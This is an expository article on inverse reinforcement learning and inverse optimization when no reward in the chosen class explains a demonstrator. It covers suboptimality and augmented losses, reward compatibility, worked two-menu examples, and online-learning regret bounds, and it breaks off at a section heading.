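# Learning a reward from demonstrations that no reward in the class explains

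## What does it mean that no reward explains a demonstrator?

Reward learning is the problem of inferring what someone wants from what they choose. An observer watches a demonstrator, who may be a person or another system, and looks for a reward function, which is a rule that gives every possible action a number. The actions the demonstrator took should score highest among those available. Economists have studied a version of this problem, called revealed preference, since the 1930s, with shoppers as the demonstrators. Operations researchers call it inverse optimization and tend to speak of costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. Machine learning researchers usually call it inverse reinforcement learning, because the behaviour they study often runs over many steps. The purpose of recovering a reward is to predict what the demonstrator would choose in new situations, or to choose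 for them.

An observer fixes a reward class in advance, such as all weighted sums of a few measured attributes, and searches only that class. Often no reward in the class makes every observed choice optimal. If the demonstrator is a shopper, for example, they may have been tired, shared a card with another shopper, or cared about something that nobody measured. The question is then what we can still guarantee about a learner.

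### Menus, rewards and gaps

In each round t the demonstrator faces a menu X_t, a set of possible actions, and takes one of them, x_t. The observer sees both the menu and the choice. A reward r explains the choice if nothing on the menu scores higher than x_t. When something does, the shortfall has a size, the suboptimality gap:

gap of x_t under r = (highest r(x) among all x in X_t) − r(x_t)

Under the true reward, which correctly measures what the demonstrator wants, these gaps measure how good the demonstrator is. Their sum over T rounds is Δ_T and their average is Δ. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2025) uses this set-up with a linear reward. Each action is a list of n numbers, its attributes, and the reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. The attributes can include squares and products of measured quantities, so linearity is less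 restrictive than it seems. *Learning in Inverse Optimization* (2023) fits quadratic objectives into its class this way.

Many kinds of human behaviour can be modelled as a choice from a menu. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treat a comparison between two robot motions as a choice from a two-item menu, and a demonstration as a choice among all the motions the person could have shown. They treat switching a robot off as a choice between stopping it and letting it continue. In the last two cases the person isn't given a list of options, so the observer has to guess the menu, and Jeon et al. warn that a wrong guess can spoil the inference. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still models all its human feedback this way.

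A task with many steps reduces to the single-action case if we treat a whole trajectory as one action. Suppose each step has a list of features, its reward is a weighted sum of those features, and a step taken t steps from now counts γ^t as much as one taken now, for some γ below 1. Adding up the discounted features along a trajectory gives one vector, and the trajectory's total discounted reward is the same weighted sum applied to that vector, however long the task.

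When chance plays a part, the demonstrator chooses a policy, a rule for what to do in each state, and the occupancy measure replaces the vector. It records how often, with discounting, the policy visits each state-action pair, and the expected total reward is linear in it. The menu is then the set of all achievable occupancy measures. When states and actions are finite, this set is a solid with flat faces, and every reward has an optimal policy at a corner. *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (2025) draws a suboptimal expert as a point inside this solid, away from the corners. A point strictly inside is optimal only under a reward for which all policies tie.

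Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* that supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a language model on answers written by experts, is also a problem of this kind. They treat the question as the context and the entire answer as one action.

### Realizable and agnostic

Demonstrations are realizable when at least one reward in the class makes all of them optimal. The feasible reward set contains all such rewards.

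A constant reward makes everything optimal, so it explains any data, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out at the start of their survey, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*. A useful class therefore has to exclude constant rewards, and "no reward explains the demonstrator" always means that no reward in such a class does. Economists usually exclude them by requiring that more of a good is better. Balcan, Daniely and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences*, also fix the scale of a linear utility by making its non-negative weights sum to one. This loses no generality, since doubling every weight changes no choice.

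An agnostic guarantee does not assume realizability and instead guarantees performance close to a named benchmark. *Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning* (2012) gives the standard form for a learner that copies an expert, in which the learner's error is, with high probability, at most the lowest error in the class plus ε. The guarantee is therefore weak if every rule in the class predicts the expert poorly. If the best rule mispredicts 8 per cent of the expert's choices and ε is one percentage point, the guarantee allows the learner to mispredict up to 9 per cent.

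Papers differ in what they assume belongs to a known class. Joshi and colleagues distinguish between two assumptions. The first is that the true reward belongs to a known class of rewards, with the demonstrator free to do anything. The second is that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a known class of policies. Having the true reward in the class does not guarantee that the demonstrations are realizable, because the demonstrator can make mistakes.

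### Two choices and three explanations

Suppose each action has two attributes, x1 and x2, and the class consists of the rewards w·x1 + (1−w)·x2 with w between 0 and 1. The demonstrator makes two choices.

The demonstrator takes (1,0) from the menu {(1,0), (0,1)}. That action is worth w and the alternative 1−w, so the choice is optimal only if w ≥ 1/2. The demonstrator takes (0,1) from the menu {(2,0), (0,1)}. That action is worth 1−w and the alternative 2w, so this choice is optimal only if w ≤ 1/3, and no w satisfies both conditions.

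No reward r that strictly increases in both attributes can explain the demonstrator's choices, even if r is not a weighted sum. The first choice requires r(1,0) ≥ r(0,1) and the second requires r(0,1) ≥ r(2,0), so r(1,0) ≥ r(2,0). But (2,0) has more of the first attribute and the same amount of the second, so r(2,0) > r(1,0), which is a contradiction.

At least three quite different histories could lie behind this pair of choices.

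The class may be too small. Suppose the first attribute is spoonfuls of salt, and the demonstrator values (1,0) at 3, (0,1) at 2 and (2,0) at 1, because one spoonful improves the dish and two ruin it. Both choices are then perfect, and the observer was wrong to assume that more is better. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives a physical example in which a person pushes a robot arm down so that it carries cups close to the table, but the robot's reward class cannot express distance to the table.

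The demonstrator may have made a mistake. If the true weight is w = 3/4, the first choice is optimal and the second has a gap of 1.5 − 0.25 = 1.25. If it is w = 1/4, the second choice is optimal and the first has a gap of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Two observations are not enough to tell which choice was the mistake. Mohajerin Esfahani, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information*, attribute such suboptimal choices to bounded rationality, which they describe by a number δ. The agent settles for any action within δ of the best.

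The choices may also conflict because no single reward produced them. For example, the records may pool the choices of two people, one with w = 3/4 who chose from the first menu and another with w = 1/4 who chose from the second, neither of whom made a mistake. The same conflict can arise when one person's wants change between the two choices.

A class can also be too small without any conflict among the choices. Suppose the demonstrator chooses (1,1) from {(3,0), (0,3), (1,1)}. Every weighted sum in the class gives (1,1) a reward of exactly 1, so it is optimal only if both 3w ≤ 1 and 3(1−w) ≤ 1, which is impossible. Yet √x1 + √x2 strictly increases in both attributes and explains the choice, since it gives (1,1) a reward of 2 and the other two actions about 1.73. The misspecification error η measures this mismatch as the distance, in a stated norm, from the true reward to the nearest member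 of the class. If √x1 + √x2 is the true reward and the norm is the largest disagreement over these three actions, η is 1, attained at w = 1/2.

That number depends on the units of the reward, which choices do not reveal. Any strictly increasing transformation of a reward leaves the best action on each menu unchanged. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues therefore count a class as too small only if it contains neither the true objective nor any such transformation of it.

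More data can sometimes separate the three histories. If the demonstrator faces the two menus repeatedly, one who likes moderate salt will make the same two choices every time, while a careless one will probably vary. But a systematic mistake also repeats, so it looks just like a preference. Bobu and colleagues concede that when a person wants something outside the robot's class, the robot may still explain the input fairly well using that class, and so mistake the misfit for slight noise. They expect this to get worse as the class grows more expressive. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues note that bounded rationality and faulty measurement can be confused in a similar way. They say the difference matters because an observer who wants to predict behaviour should filter out measurement errors but keep the agent's own mistakes.

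When the demonstrator is a shopper, there is an exact test for whether their choices conflict. One bundle is revealed preferred to another if the shopper bought it when the other cost no more, and strictly revealed preferred if the other cost less. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite list of purchases fits some continuous, concave, strictly increasing utility if and only if no chain of revealed preferences that leads from a bundle back to itself includes a strict preference. A linear program can check this condition.

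The test depends on knowing the menu, as an example from Dziewulski and colleagues shows. A shopper buys one unit of the first good when the prices are 3 and 2, and one unit of the second when they are 2 and 3. If the goods are divisible, these choices contradict each other, because each time the shopper could have bought one and a half units of the other good for the same money. If the goods come only in whole units, the shopper could have bought only one unit of the other good, so a shopper who cares only about the number of units has chosen optimally both times.

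Admitting every increasing concave utility, as Afriat's result may suggest, would make the class too large for learning to predict purchases. Balcan and colleagues cite a result of Beigman and Vohra that if utilities are assumed only to be increasing and concave, no finite number of purchases is enough to learn to predict the next ones. A class must be small to be learnable, so it will often fail to explain some demonstrators.

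A good fit also doesn't prove that the learned reward is correct. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a misspecified expert as one whose behaviour fits a nearby reward instead of the true one, as when a person is slightly mistaken about the objective of the task. Suppose the true weight in the two-menu setting is 0.45, but the demonstrator acts as though it were 0.7. They take (1,0) and then (2,0). The weights that explain both choices are those from 1/2 upwards, so the feasible set excludes the true weight.

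This matters for AI because developers use reward learning when they cannot write down what people want. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls it unreasonable to assume that human annotators behave like some member of a class of neural networks. A learner that assumes some reward in its class fits will return one even when none does, and a system will then optimise it. Tracking uncertainty does not protect against this on its own because, as Bobu and colleagues observe, the usual methods weigh which hypothesis is correct without checking whether any of them is.

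### What to measure a learner against

Regret is the total amount by which a learner falls short of a benchmark, and guarantees in this field use three benchmarks that are easy to confuse. The first is the demonstrator's own value, the total true reward of the actions they took. The second is the optimal value, the total true reward from taking the truly best action on every menu. The third is the value of the best member of the class, which here means the most true reward someone can earn by picking a single reward from the class and acting optimally for it on every menu.

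| What lies behind the two choices | Demonstrator's value | Optimal value | Best member of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward outside the class (3, 2 and 1 for one spoonful, none and two) | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| True reward inside the class, w = 3/4, second choice a slip | 1 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Two people, w = 3/4 and w = 1/4, each scored by their own reward | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 |

Whether the demonstrator does better or worse than the best member of the class depends on why no reward in the class explains them. If the class cannot express the demonstrator's tastes, the demonstrator does better than every member, so a learner that equals the best member still does worse than the demonstrator. A careless demonstrator does much worse than the best member, and a learner that merely equals them repeats their mistake.

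Sakaue and colleagues have good reason to measure regret against the demonstrator's own actions. If a demonstrator plays the all-zeros action in every round, their behaviour carries no information about the weights, so in the worst case any learner's shortfall against the optimal value grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Joshi and colleagues also aim to come within ε of the demonstrator's value.

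Regret against the optimum exceeds regret against the demonstrator by exactly Δ_T. If a demonstrator falls short of the optimum by an average of 0.05 per round over 1,000 rounds, Δ_T is 50, and a learner that finishes 10 behind the demonstrator finishes 60 behind the optimum. A small regret against the demonstrator therefore implies a small regret against the optimum only if Δ_T is also small.

The learner cannot compute any of the figures in the table, because it observes menus and choices but not rewards. To search for the best member of the class, it needs a score it can compute from the choices alone.

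## How is a reward scored when none fits the demonstrations?

Ideally, an observer would score a candidate reward by how much true reward they would lose by acting on it, but computing that loss requires the true reward. *Learning in Inverse Optimization* points out that swapping the roles of the two rewards gives a quantity the observer can compute. This quantity is how far the demonstrator's action falls short of the best action under the candidate reward.

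### The suboptimality loss

Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues proposed this quantity as a score and named it the suboptimality loss. Take a linear reward with weights c, and write ⟨c, x⟩ for the weighted sum of the attributes of action x. The loss in round t is

ℓ_t(c) = (highest ⟨c, x⟩ among all x in X_t) − ⟨c, x_t⟩

Under a candidate reward c, the gap between the best action's reward and the chosen action's reward is zero when c explains the choice and positive otherwise. Under the true reward, this is the demonstrator's gap, so the true reward scores exactly Δ_T over T rounds. If the true reward lies outside the class, and the nearest member differs from it by at most η on every action, that member scores at most Δ_T + 2ηT, because in each round the error can raise the best action's reward by η and lower the chosen action's by η. If even the best-scoring member has a high total, either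 the demonstrator is careless or the class is poor, but the total does not show which.

The loss is the maximum of ⟨c, x⟩ − ⟨c, x_t⟩ over all actions x. Each of these differences is linear in c, and a maximum of linear functions is convex, so a method that keeps moving downhill can't get stuck at a minimum that is only local. If x̂_t is a best action under c, then x̂_t − x_t is a subgradient of the loss, the equivalent of a slope for a function with kinks. Sakaue and colleagues use this fact to update c by subtracting a small multiple of the subgradient.

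For example, suppose the weights are (0.6, 0.4) and the demonstrator chooses (0,1) from {(2,0), (0,1)}. Under these weights, (2,0) has the higher reward, so the loss is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8 and the subgradient is (2,−1). Subtracting a tenth of the subgradient gives weights (0.4, 0.5), which reduce the loss to 0.3.

Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues also define a bounded-rationality loss for a demonstrator who accepts any choice within δ of the best. It subtracts δ from each suboptimality loss and counts negative results as zero. If δ is unknown, the observer can look for the smallest δ that lets some reward in the class bring every loss to zero. They propose this only for data with no other source of error. Otherwise a single misrecorded choice could determine δ for the whole data set.

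### Scores that compare actions

An observer who only wants to predict behaviour can score a candidate reward by comparing actions directly. *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data* (Aswani, Shen and Siddiq, 2015) uses the squared distance between the observed action and the nearest action that is optimal under that reward. The cruder zero-one loss counts wrong predictions.

Counting a reward's mistakes is more complicated when several actions tie for best. Fatemi, Maskan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization*, distinguish a lenient count from a strict one. The lenient count records a mistake only when the observed action is not among the candidate reward's best actions. The strict count records one whenever the action the learner would take differs from the observed action. In their example, a demonstrator choosing a point in a square always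 picks a right-hand corner, the bottom one in one context and the top one in another. A reward that depends only on horizontal position makes no mistakes on the lenient count, since it makes every point on the right-hand edge optimal. But it does not determine whether the demonstrator will go to the top or the bottom.

When some reward explains every demonstration, Fatemi and colleagues bound the lenient error on new menus. With d unknown weights and T demonstrations, the error is at most 2(d + ln(1/β))/T with probability 1 − β, provided T is large enough and the learner uses a suitable fixed rule to choose among the rewards that fit. For 10 weights, 1,000 demonstrations and 95 per cent confidence, the bound is 2.6 per cent. In the proof, each demonstration is a constraint that the learned reward satisfies, so the bound does not apply when no reward fits.

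A small suboptimality loss sometimes guarantees that the predicted action is close to the demonstrated one. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues show that if every reward in the class curves downwards by at least a fixed amount γ, the squared distance between the two actions is at most 2/γ times the suboptimality loss. With γ = 0.5, an average loss of 0.02 implies an average squared distance of at most 0.08. Linear rewards have no curvature, so the bound doesn't apply to them. With weights (0.334, 0.666), choosing (0,1) over (2,0) has a loss of only 0.002, but the predicted action is (2,0), so the squared distance is 5.

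### Scoring the two-menu example

The demonstrator in the earlier example takes (1,0) from {(1,0), (0,1)} and then (0,1) from {(2,0), (0,1)}. With the reward class w·x1 + (1−w)·x2, the suboptimality loss is max(0, 1−2w) on the first menu and max(0, 3w−1) on the second.

| w | Loss, first menu | Loss, second menu | Total loss | Wrong predictions | Total squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
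| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 2 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1, plus a tie | 2 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 | 7 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 5 |

Every weight gives at least one wrong prediction, and the zero-one loss is the same at w = 0.2 and w = 0.6. The suboptimality loss is higher at 0.6 because the mistake there is larger. Its total is 1−2w for w up to 1/3, w between 1/3 and 1/2, and 3w−1 above 1/2, so its minimum is 1/3, at w = 1/3.

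At that minimum, w = 1/3, the learner mispredicts the first choice and is indifferent on the second menu, so it gets both choices wrong if it breaks the tie the wrong way. The smallest slack that explains both choices is δ = 0.2, at w = 0.4, where the learner mispredicts both. So a reward can predict choices poorly even when every observed choice is nearly optimal under it.

Minimizing the total loss also does not recover the demonstrator's weight. If the true weight is 3/4 and the second choice was a mistake, the true reward has a total loss of 1.25, almost four times the minimum. A slack of 1.25 would include the true weight, but also every other weight from 0 to 3/4.

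### Scoring a whole policy

In tasks with many steps the same idea applies to policies. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, define the (non)compatibility of a reward r as

C(r) = J*(r) − J^E(r)

where J*(r) is the highest expected total reward that any policy can earn under r, and J^E(r) is what the expert's policy earns. This is the suboptimality loss of the expert's whole policy. The brackets in the name are there because a larger number means a less compatible reward.

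In their example, an expert can eat a muffin, a cake or a soup, and eats the muffin. One candidate reward gives the muffin 0.99, the cake 1 and the soup 0. Another gives the cake 1 and the other two 0. Neither makes the muffin optimal, so the feasible reward set excludes both. The first has a (non)compatibility of 0.01 and the second of 1, which matches the intuition that the first is nearly right. Swapping the first reward's values for cake and soup leaves its score at 0.01, because the score doesn't depend on which of the rejected options has the higher value.

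An example in the same paper shows how much information the all-or-nothing test discards. Suppose a task has 1,000 equally likely states and a single decision, and every reward in the class assigns some fixed value to action A and zero to action B. If the expert takes A in every state but one, the test rules out every reward in the class except the constant zero. Yet the reward that gives 1 for action A has a (non)compatibility of only 1/1,000.

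To score a candidate reward, an algorithm estimates J^E(r) by averaging the reward over the expert's recorded trajectories, then estimates J*(r) by exploring the environment. The score is the difference between the two estimates, and the algorithm accepts the candidate if it is below a chosen threshold. If the estimated score is within ε of the true one, the algorithm can misjudge only candidates whose true score is within ε of the threshold. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, show that when rewards and transitions are linear in known features, the number of demonstrations needed depends on the number of features and the length of the task, but not on the number of states.

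For experts known to be imperfect, *Reward Compatibility* replaces the target of zero with an interval. The observer states that the expert's gap under the true reward lies between L and U, and the score is the distance from C(r) to that interval. When L is above zero, the score penalises a reward that explains the expert perfectly, because the observer has said that the expert makes mistakes.

A positive L also removes convexity. Suppose the two menus above are equally likely starting states, so that C is half the total loss, and let L = 0.25 and U = 0.5. The weights from 0 to 1/4 and from 1/2 to 2/3 then have a perfect score. The weight with the lowest suboptimality loss, 1/3, lies between these two ranges.

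### Rewards that fit any data

A constant reward explains any data, so its suboptimality loss is always zero. With linear rewards, setting every weight to zero gives such a reward, and an algorithm that minimises the loss over all possible weights can return it as a perfect fit. Halving every weight also halves every loss, so the algorithm can lower the loss just by shrinking the weights. According to Lazzati and colleagues' 2024 paper, the all-zero reward is the only one that fits in a sequential task with linear rewards if there is no step at which a flat boundary separates the features of the expert's actions from those of the rejected actions.

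The usual remedy is to fix the size of the weights. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues compare several ways to do it:

- If more of every attribute is better, the weights can be non-negative and sum to one. This is a convex set, so the problem stays easy.
- If the signs are unknown, the observer can require the largest weight, ignoring its sign, to equal one. The allowed weights then form the surface of a cube. That surface isn't convex, but with n attributes it has 2n flat faces, and the observer can solve one convex problem on each.
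- If there is already a good guess at the reward, the observer can search only within some distance of it. This excludes the all-zero weights only if that distance is smaller than the guess itself.

Fatemi and colleagues require a convex set that contains at most one multiple of any weight vector. Fixing one weight at 1 meets this requirement when the sign of that weight is known.

These choices are harmless when some reward fits, because scaling a reward does not change which options it predicts. When none fits, these choices can change which reward scores best. In the two-menu example, suppose the observer fixes the first weight at 1 and leaves the second, b, free. The total loss is then 1 for every b between 1 and 2, which corresponds to w between 1/3 and 1/2 in the earlier notation. The single best weight has become an interval, and most weights in it mispredict both choices.

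Normalising the weights can also fail to exclude constant rewards. If the observer adds a third attribute that equals 1 for every action, putting all the weight on it still gives non-negative weights that sum to one, but every action gets the same reward and every menu becomes a tie. *Learning in Inverse Optimization* therefore warns against features that do not vary with the action.

Lazzati and colleagues bound rewards between −1 and 1, which limits how large they can be but not how small. Dividing the bad muffin reward by 100 gives the muffin 0, the cake 0.01 and the soup 0. The reward still ranks the three foods as before, but its (non)compatibility falls from 1 to 0.01, the same as the good candidate's. A threshold on this score is therefore meaningful only if the candidates have comparable scales.

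### Noisy actions

A score might still be useful if its errors shrank as data accumulated. Aswani and colleagues study this for convex menus and rewards that are concave in the action, and distinguish two properties. An estimator is risk consistent if, as data accumulates, its expected prediction error approaches the lowest that any member of the class achieves. It is estimation consistent if its estimates approach the true parameters.

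Risk consistency does not require the true reward to be in the class, so it is an agnostic guarantee. Aswani and colleagues prove that minimising squared distance has this property when every reward in the class is strictly concave, which rules out ties. For other concave rewards they prove a weaker version, in which the prediction can be any action within a small tolerance of the best. Estimation consistency also requires that a true parameter exist and that different parameters lead to different choices. The noise must have mean zero and be independent of the context and the true action, and ties must have probability zero. None of these results gives the rate at which the errors shrink.

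They also prove that two earlier methods, which minimise how much the observed actions violate conditions for optimality, can converge to the wrong parameters. They explain that noise changes the action, while these methods measure changes in reward and violations of constraints.

A small problem from *Duality Approach to Bilevel Programs with a Convex Lower Level* (2016) helps show when this matters. An agent sees a number u and picks y between −1 and 1 to maximise −(θ+u)y, so it picks −1 when θ+u is positive and 1 when it is negative. Suppose u is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the true θ is 0.5, and each record of y is too high or too low by exactly 1, with equal probability. Some records then fall outside the allowed range, where the suboptimality loss can be negative. If the observer keeps the negative values, the errors cancel on average, and the expected loss is still smallest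 at θ = 0.5. *Learning in Inverse Optimization* suggests setting negative losses to zero as one way to handle such records. The errors then no longer cancel, and with unlimited data the minimum moves to θ = 0.3.

Even without this clipping, errors that stay on the menu do not cancel. Suppose the true weight is w = 3/4 and the demonstrator faces {(1,0), (0,1)} and {(20,0), (0,10)} equally often. The right choices are (1,0) and (20,0), but one record in ten on each menu shows the other action. Under the true weight, the average losses on the two menus are 0.05 and 1.25, which sum to 1.3. Under w = 1/3 they are 0.3 and 0. More data does not change these averages, so minimizing the suboptimality loss gives w = 1/3, where the learner gets the first menu wrong every time. The few errors on the high-stakes menu outweigh the many correct records on the other. If a tie counts as a mistake, the zero-one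 loss is lowest for weights above 1/2, which all predict the right choice on both menus.

The scores that track predictions are hard to minimise. Aswani and colleagues prove that minimising squared distance is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. In their proof, they consider an agent who picks the number closest to a product a·b·c, where a, b and c each come from a different unknown list and the context determines which entries are used. Finding the lists that best match the observed numbers is the same as finding the best approximation of a three-dimensional table by a product of three lists, which was already known to be NP-hard.

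They offer two ways around this. The first solves a convex problem at each point on a grid of parameter values, which is practical for up to four or five parameters. With 100 values for each of five parameters, the grid has ten billion points. The second averages the actions taken in similar contexts to remove noise, then fits a reward to the averages. Its running time grows only polynomially with the number of parameters, but the guarantee on the averaging step is weak. With one context variable and a million observations, the bound on the error in an averaged action is still about 0.46.

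### Adding a margin

*Learning in Inverse Optimization* proposes a compromise, the augmented suboptimality loss:

highest value of r(x) − r(x_t) + d(x_t, x) among all x in X_t

where d is a distance between actions. The loss is zero only if the observed action beats each alternative by at least the distance between them. For linear rewards it is still convex. It is also never smaller than the distance between the observed action and a predicted one. To see this, put the predicted action in for x. Its reward is at least that of the observed action, so the expression is at least d. Driving the augmented loss down therefore forces the predictions closer to the observed actions, which the plain suboptimality loss does not do for linear rewards.

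When some rewards fit the demonstrations, *Learning in Inverse Optimization* picks the incenter, the weight vector with the largest angle to the boundary of the feasible set, because small changes in the data are least likely to rule it out. The method extends this to the case where no reward fits by letting each demonstration fall short of its margin, then minimising the average shortfall plus a penalty on large weights. When the menu of options is finite, this is closely related to the structured support vector machine, a standard method for predicting objects such as routes or sequences.

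If d is 0.1 for any two different actions and the weights still sum to one, the minimum in the two-menu example moves from w = 1/3 to w = 0.3. At w = 0.3, (0,1) is worth 0.7 and (2,0) is worth 0.6, so the two actions on the second menu are no longer tied and the learner predicts that choice correctly.

The margin also gives constant rewards a positive loss, since they never score the demonstrated choice above the alternative. This loss isn't always enough to rule them out. Take the original two choices, set d to 1, and require only that the weights be non-negative. The all-zero weights have a total loss of 2, and no other weights do better. With any penalty on large weights, the learner will return the constant reward. If the demonstrator makes the second choice three times instead of once, the all-zero weights have a loss of 4, while the weights (0,1) have a loss of only 2. The margin thus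 protects against the constant reward when most of the data agree, but not when the choices are evenly split.

With the noisy high-stakes menu, the result depends on how the weights are normalised. If d is 1 and the weights sum to 1, the minimum is at w = 11/30, which still predicts the low-stakes menu incorrectly. If the weights need only be non-negative, the minimum is at (0.05, 0), which predicts both menus correctly.

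*Learning in Inverse Optimization* proves that the augmented loss is zero exactly when the observed action is optimal, a property it calls consistency. This differs from the large-sample consistency that Aswani and colleagues study, and it needs an assumption about margins that the paper describes as strong. The paper also compares six methods on simulated decisions that mix continuous and yes-or-no variables, with 100 demonstrations for each of ten random true rewards. The augmented loss gave the most accurate rewards and predictions. Its faster variant took 694 seconds, against 607 for the plain suboptimality loss and 1,336 for squared distance. But the simulated expert always chose optimally for a reward in the class, so the comparison does not test how the loss performs when no reward fits.

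## Can a learner do as well as the best reward in its class?

If the class is a bounded convex set of weights, a learner can explain a demonstrator's choices almost as well as the best reward in the class, whatever the demonstrator does. But the learner cannot always earn as much true reward as the best member of the class, because the demonstrator's choices may not be enough to identify that member.

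### Learning one choice at a time

Bärmann, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *An Online-Learning Approach to Inverse Optimization*, treat reward learning as a game over T rounds. In each round the learner has a weight vector c_t, sees the menu X_t and takes x̂_t, the best action under those weights. It then sees the demonstrator's action x_t and adjusts the weights. One of their algorithms, online gradient descent, uses the rule

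c_{t+1} = the member of the class nearest to c_t − s(x̂_t − x_t)

where s is a small step size. This is the subgradient step on the suboptimality loss described earlier, followed by a move back into the class if the step leaves it.

Let D be the largest distance between two weight vectors in the class, and K the largest distance between two actions on the same menu. Then, for every fixed u in the class,

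Σ ℓ_t(c_t) + Σ ⟨u, x_t − x̂_t⟩ ≤ DK√T

where both sums run over the T rounds. The first sum is the total suboptimality loss of the learner's changing weights. The second is the learner's regret against the demonstrator, measured as if u were the true reward.

To prove this, follow the squared distance between c_t and u. The gradient step changes it by −2s⟨c_t − u, x̂_t − x_t⟩ + s²‖x̂_t − x_t‖². Moving to the nearest member of the class cannot increase it, because the class is convex and contains u. The squared distance starts at D² or less and never falls below zero, so adding up the changes gives

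2s Σ ⟨c_t − u, x̂_t − x_t⟩ ≤ D² + s²K²T

Dividing by 2s and setting s = D/(K√T) makes the right-hand side DK√T. The left-hand side is then the two sums in the bound, since ⟨c_t, x̂_t − x_t⟩ is the loss ℓ_t(c_t). If T is unknown, a step size that shrinks with t gives a bound 1.5 times as large.

The proof does not depend on why the demonstrator took x_t. Bärmann and colleagues state their theorem for optimal demonstrators, then remark that the upper bound does not require optimality. Sakaue and colleagues note that the bound holds for any comparison vector, not just the true one.

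Because losses are never negative, it follows that if the true reward is in the class, the learner's total true reward is at most DK√T below the demonstrator's. Because the loss is also convex, the learner's total loss is at most DK√T above that of the best fixed reward in the class. In the earlier two-menu example, D is √2 and K is √5, so the bound is √(10T). That is 100 after 1,000 rounds, or 0.1 per round, and 1,000 after 100,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round.

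Bärmann and colleagues also analyse a multiplicative-weights algorithm for non-negative weights that sum to one. Its bound is 2M√(T ln n), where n is the number of attributes and M is the most that any one attribute varies within a menu. With 1,000 attributes that each vary by at most 1, this is about 5.3√T, while the bound for gradient descent can be as large as 45√T. The published algorithm divides each round's difference by its own size. If the demonstrator makes mistakes, some terms in the sum can be negative, and the proof then works only if the divisor is the same in every round.

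A simpler rule uses, in each round, the reward with the lowest total loss so far. Bärmann and colleagues give a counterexample in which this rule's average regret does not shrink to zero. Adding a strongly convex penalty on the weights, which keeps them from changing abruptly between rounds, restores a √T bound on the suboptimality loss.

They also tested multiplicative weights on simulated shoppers choosing among 1,000 indivisible goods within a budget. The average of the two sums in the bound fell from 0.20 after 10 rounds to 0.03 after 100, and below 0.01 after 1,000. The learned weights did not converge to the true ones, and the total absolute difference settled at about 0.1. The shoppers always chose optimally, so the experiment does not test the agnostic guarantee.

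### From rounds to random samples

Suppose now that the demonstrations are independent draws from a fixed distribution and the learner must settle on one reward at the end. It can use c̄, the average of c_1, …, c_T. Each c_t depends only on earlier rounds, so its loss in round t is an unbiased estimate of its expected loss on a new menu. By convexity, the expected loss of c̄ is at most the average of these expected losses. Therefore, on average over samples,

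expected loss of c̄ ≤ lowest expected loss in the class + DK/√T

Bärmann and colleagues prove this for optimal demonstrators, for whom the lowest expected loss is zero, and the same steps prove it for any demonstrator. In the two-menu example, 4,000 demonstrations reduce the last term to 0.05.

The guarantee on the learner's actions does not apply to actions chosen with the averaged weights c̄. A small change in the weights can switch the best action, so acting on the average can be worse than acting on any of the weights being averaged. The learner can instead act on one of c_1, …, c_T picked at random. For each u in the class, the learner's expected shortfall against the demonstrator is then at most DK/√T per menu. In the shopping experiment, when learning stopped after 100 rounds, choices made with the final weights were still almost as good as those made with the true weights, while choices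 made with the averaged weights were much worse.

Bounds for independent samples are more usually proved by uniform convergence. With enough demonstrations, the average sample loss is close to the expected loss for every reward in the class at once, so the reward with the lowest sample loss is nearly the best. A simple proof covers the class with a fine grid and bounds the sampling error at each grid point. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of attributes n, so the bound shrinks roughly like √(n ln T/T). For the two-menu class and 4,000 demonstrations, the bound on the excess loss is about 0.17 with 95 per cent confidence. This is weaker than the bound for gradient descent, but it applies to any method that finds the reward with the lowest sample loss.

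Learning is much faster when some reward explains every demonstration. Fatemi and colleagues then obtain error rates proportional to 1/T instead of 1/√T, where T is the number of demonstrations. Under their earlier bound, a prediction counted as correct if the demonstrated action tied for best. They extend the bound to the action the learner takes by requiring each demonstrated action to beat every alternative by a margin and choosing among the rewards that satisfy this. With d unknown weights, the expected error on a new menu is at most d/(T+1), or about 1 per cent for 10 weights and 1,000 demonstrations.

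A symmetry argument explains this figure. Each demonstration is a constraint on the weights, and in a convex problem with d unknowns, at most d constraints determine the solution. Removing any other constraint leaves the solution unchanged. The new menu can be treated as one more demonstration, which makes T+1 in total. The learner can mispredict it only if it is one of the at most d demonstrations that determine the solution, and it is equally likely to be any of the T+1.

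Fatemi and colleagues also prove that no learner can improve on the d/T rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case. For learners that act round by round on randomly drawn menus, they prove regret of order d log(T/d) against the optimal demonstrator. They list earlier bounds of order d log T for menus chosen by an adversary. Newer work may have removed the logarithm, since *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (2026) cites a September 2026 paper titled *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*.

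These fast rates do not apply when no reward fits every demonstration, and Fatemi and colleagues name noisy demonstrations as an important next step.

### Explaining best is not performing best

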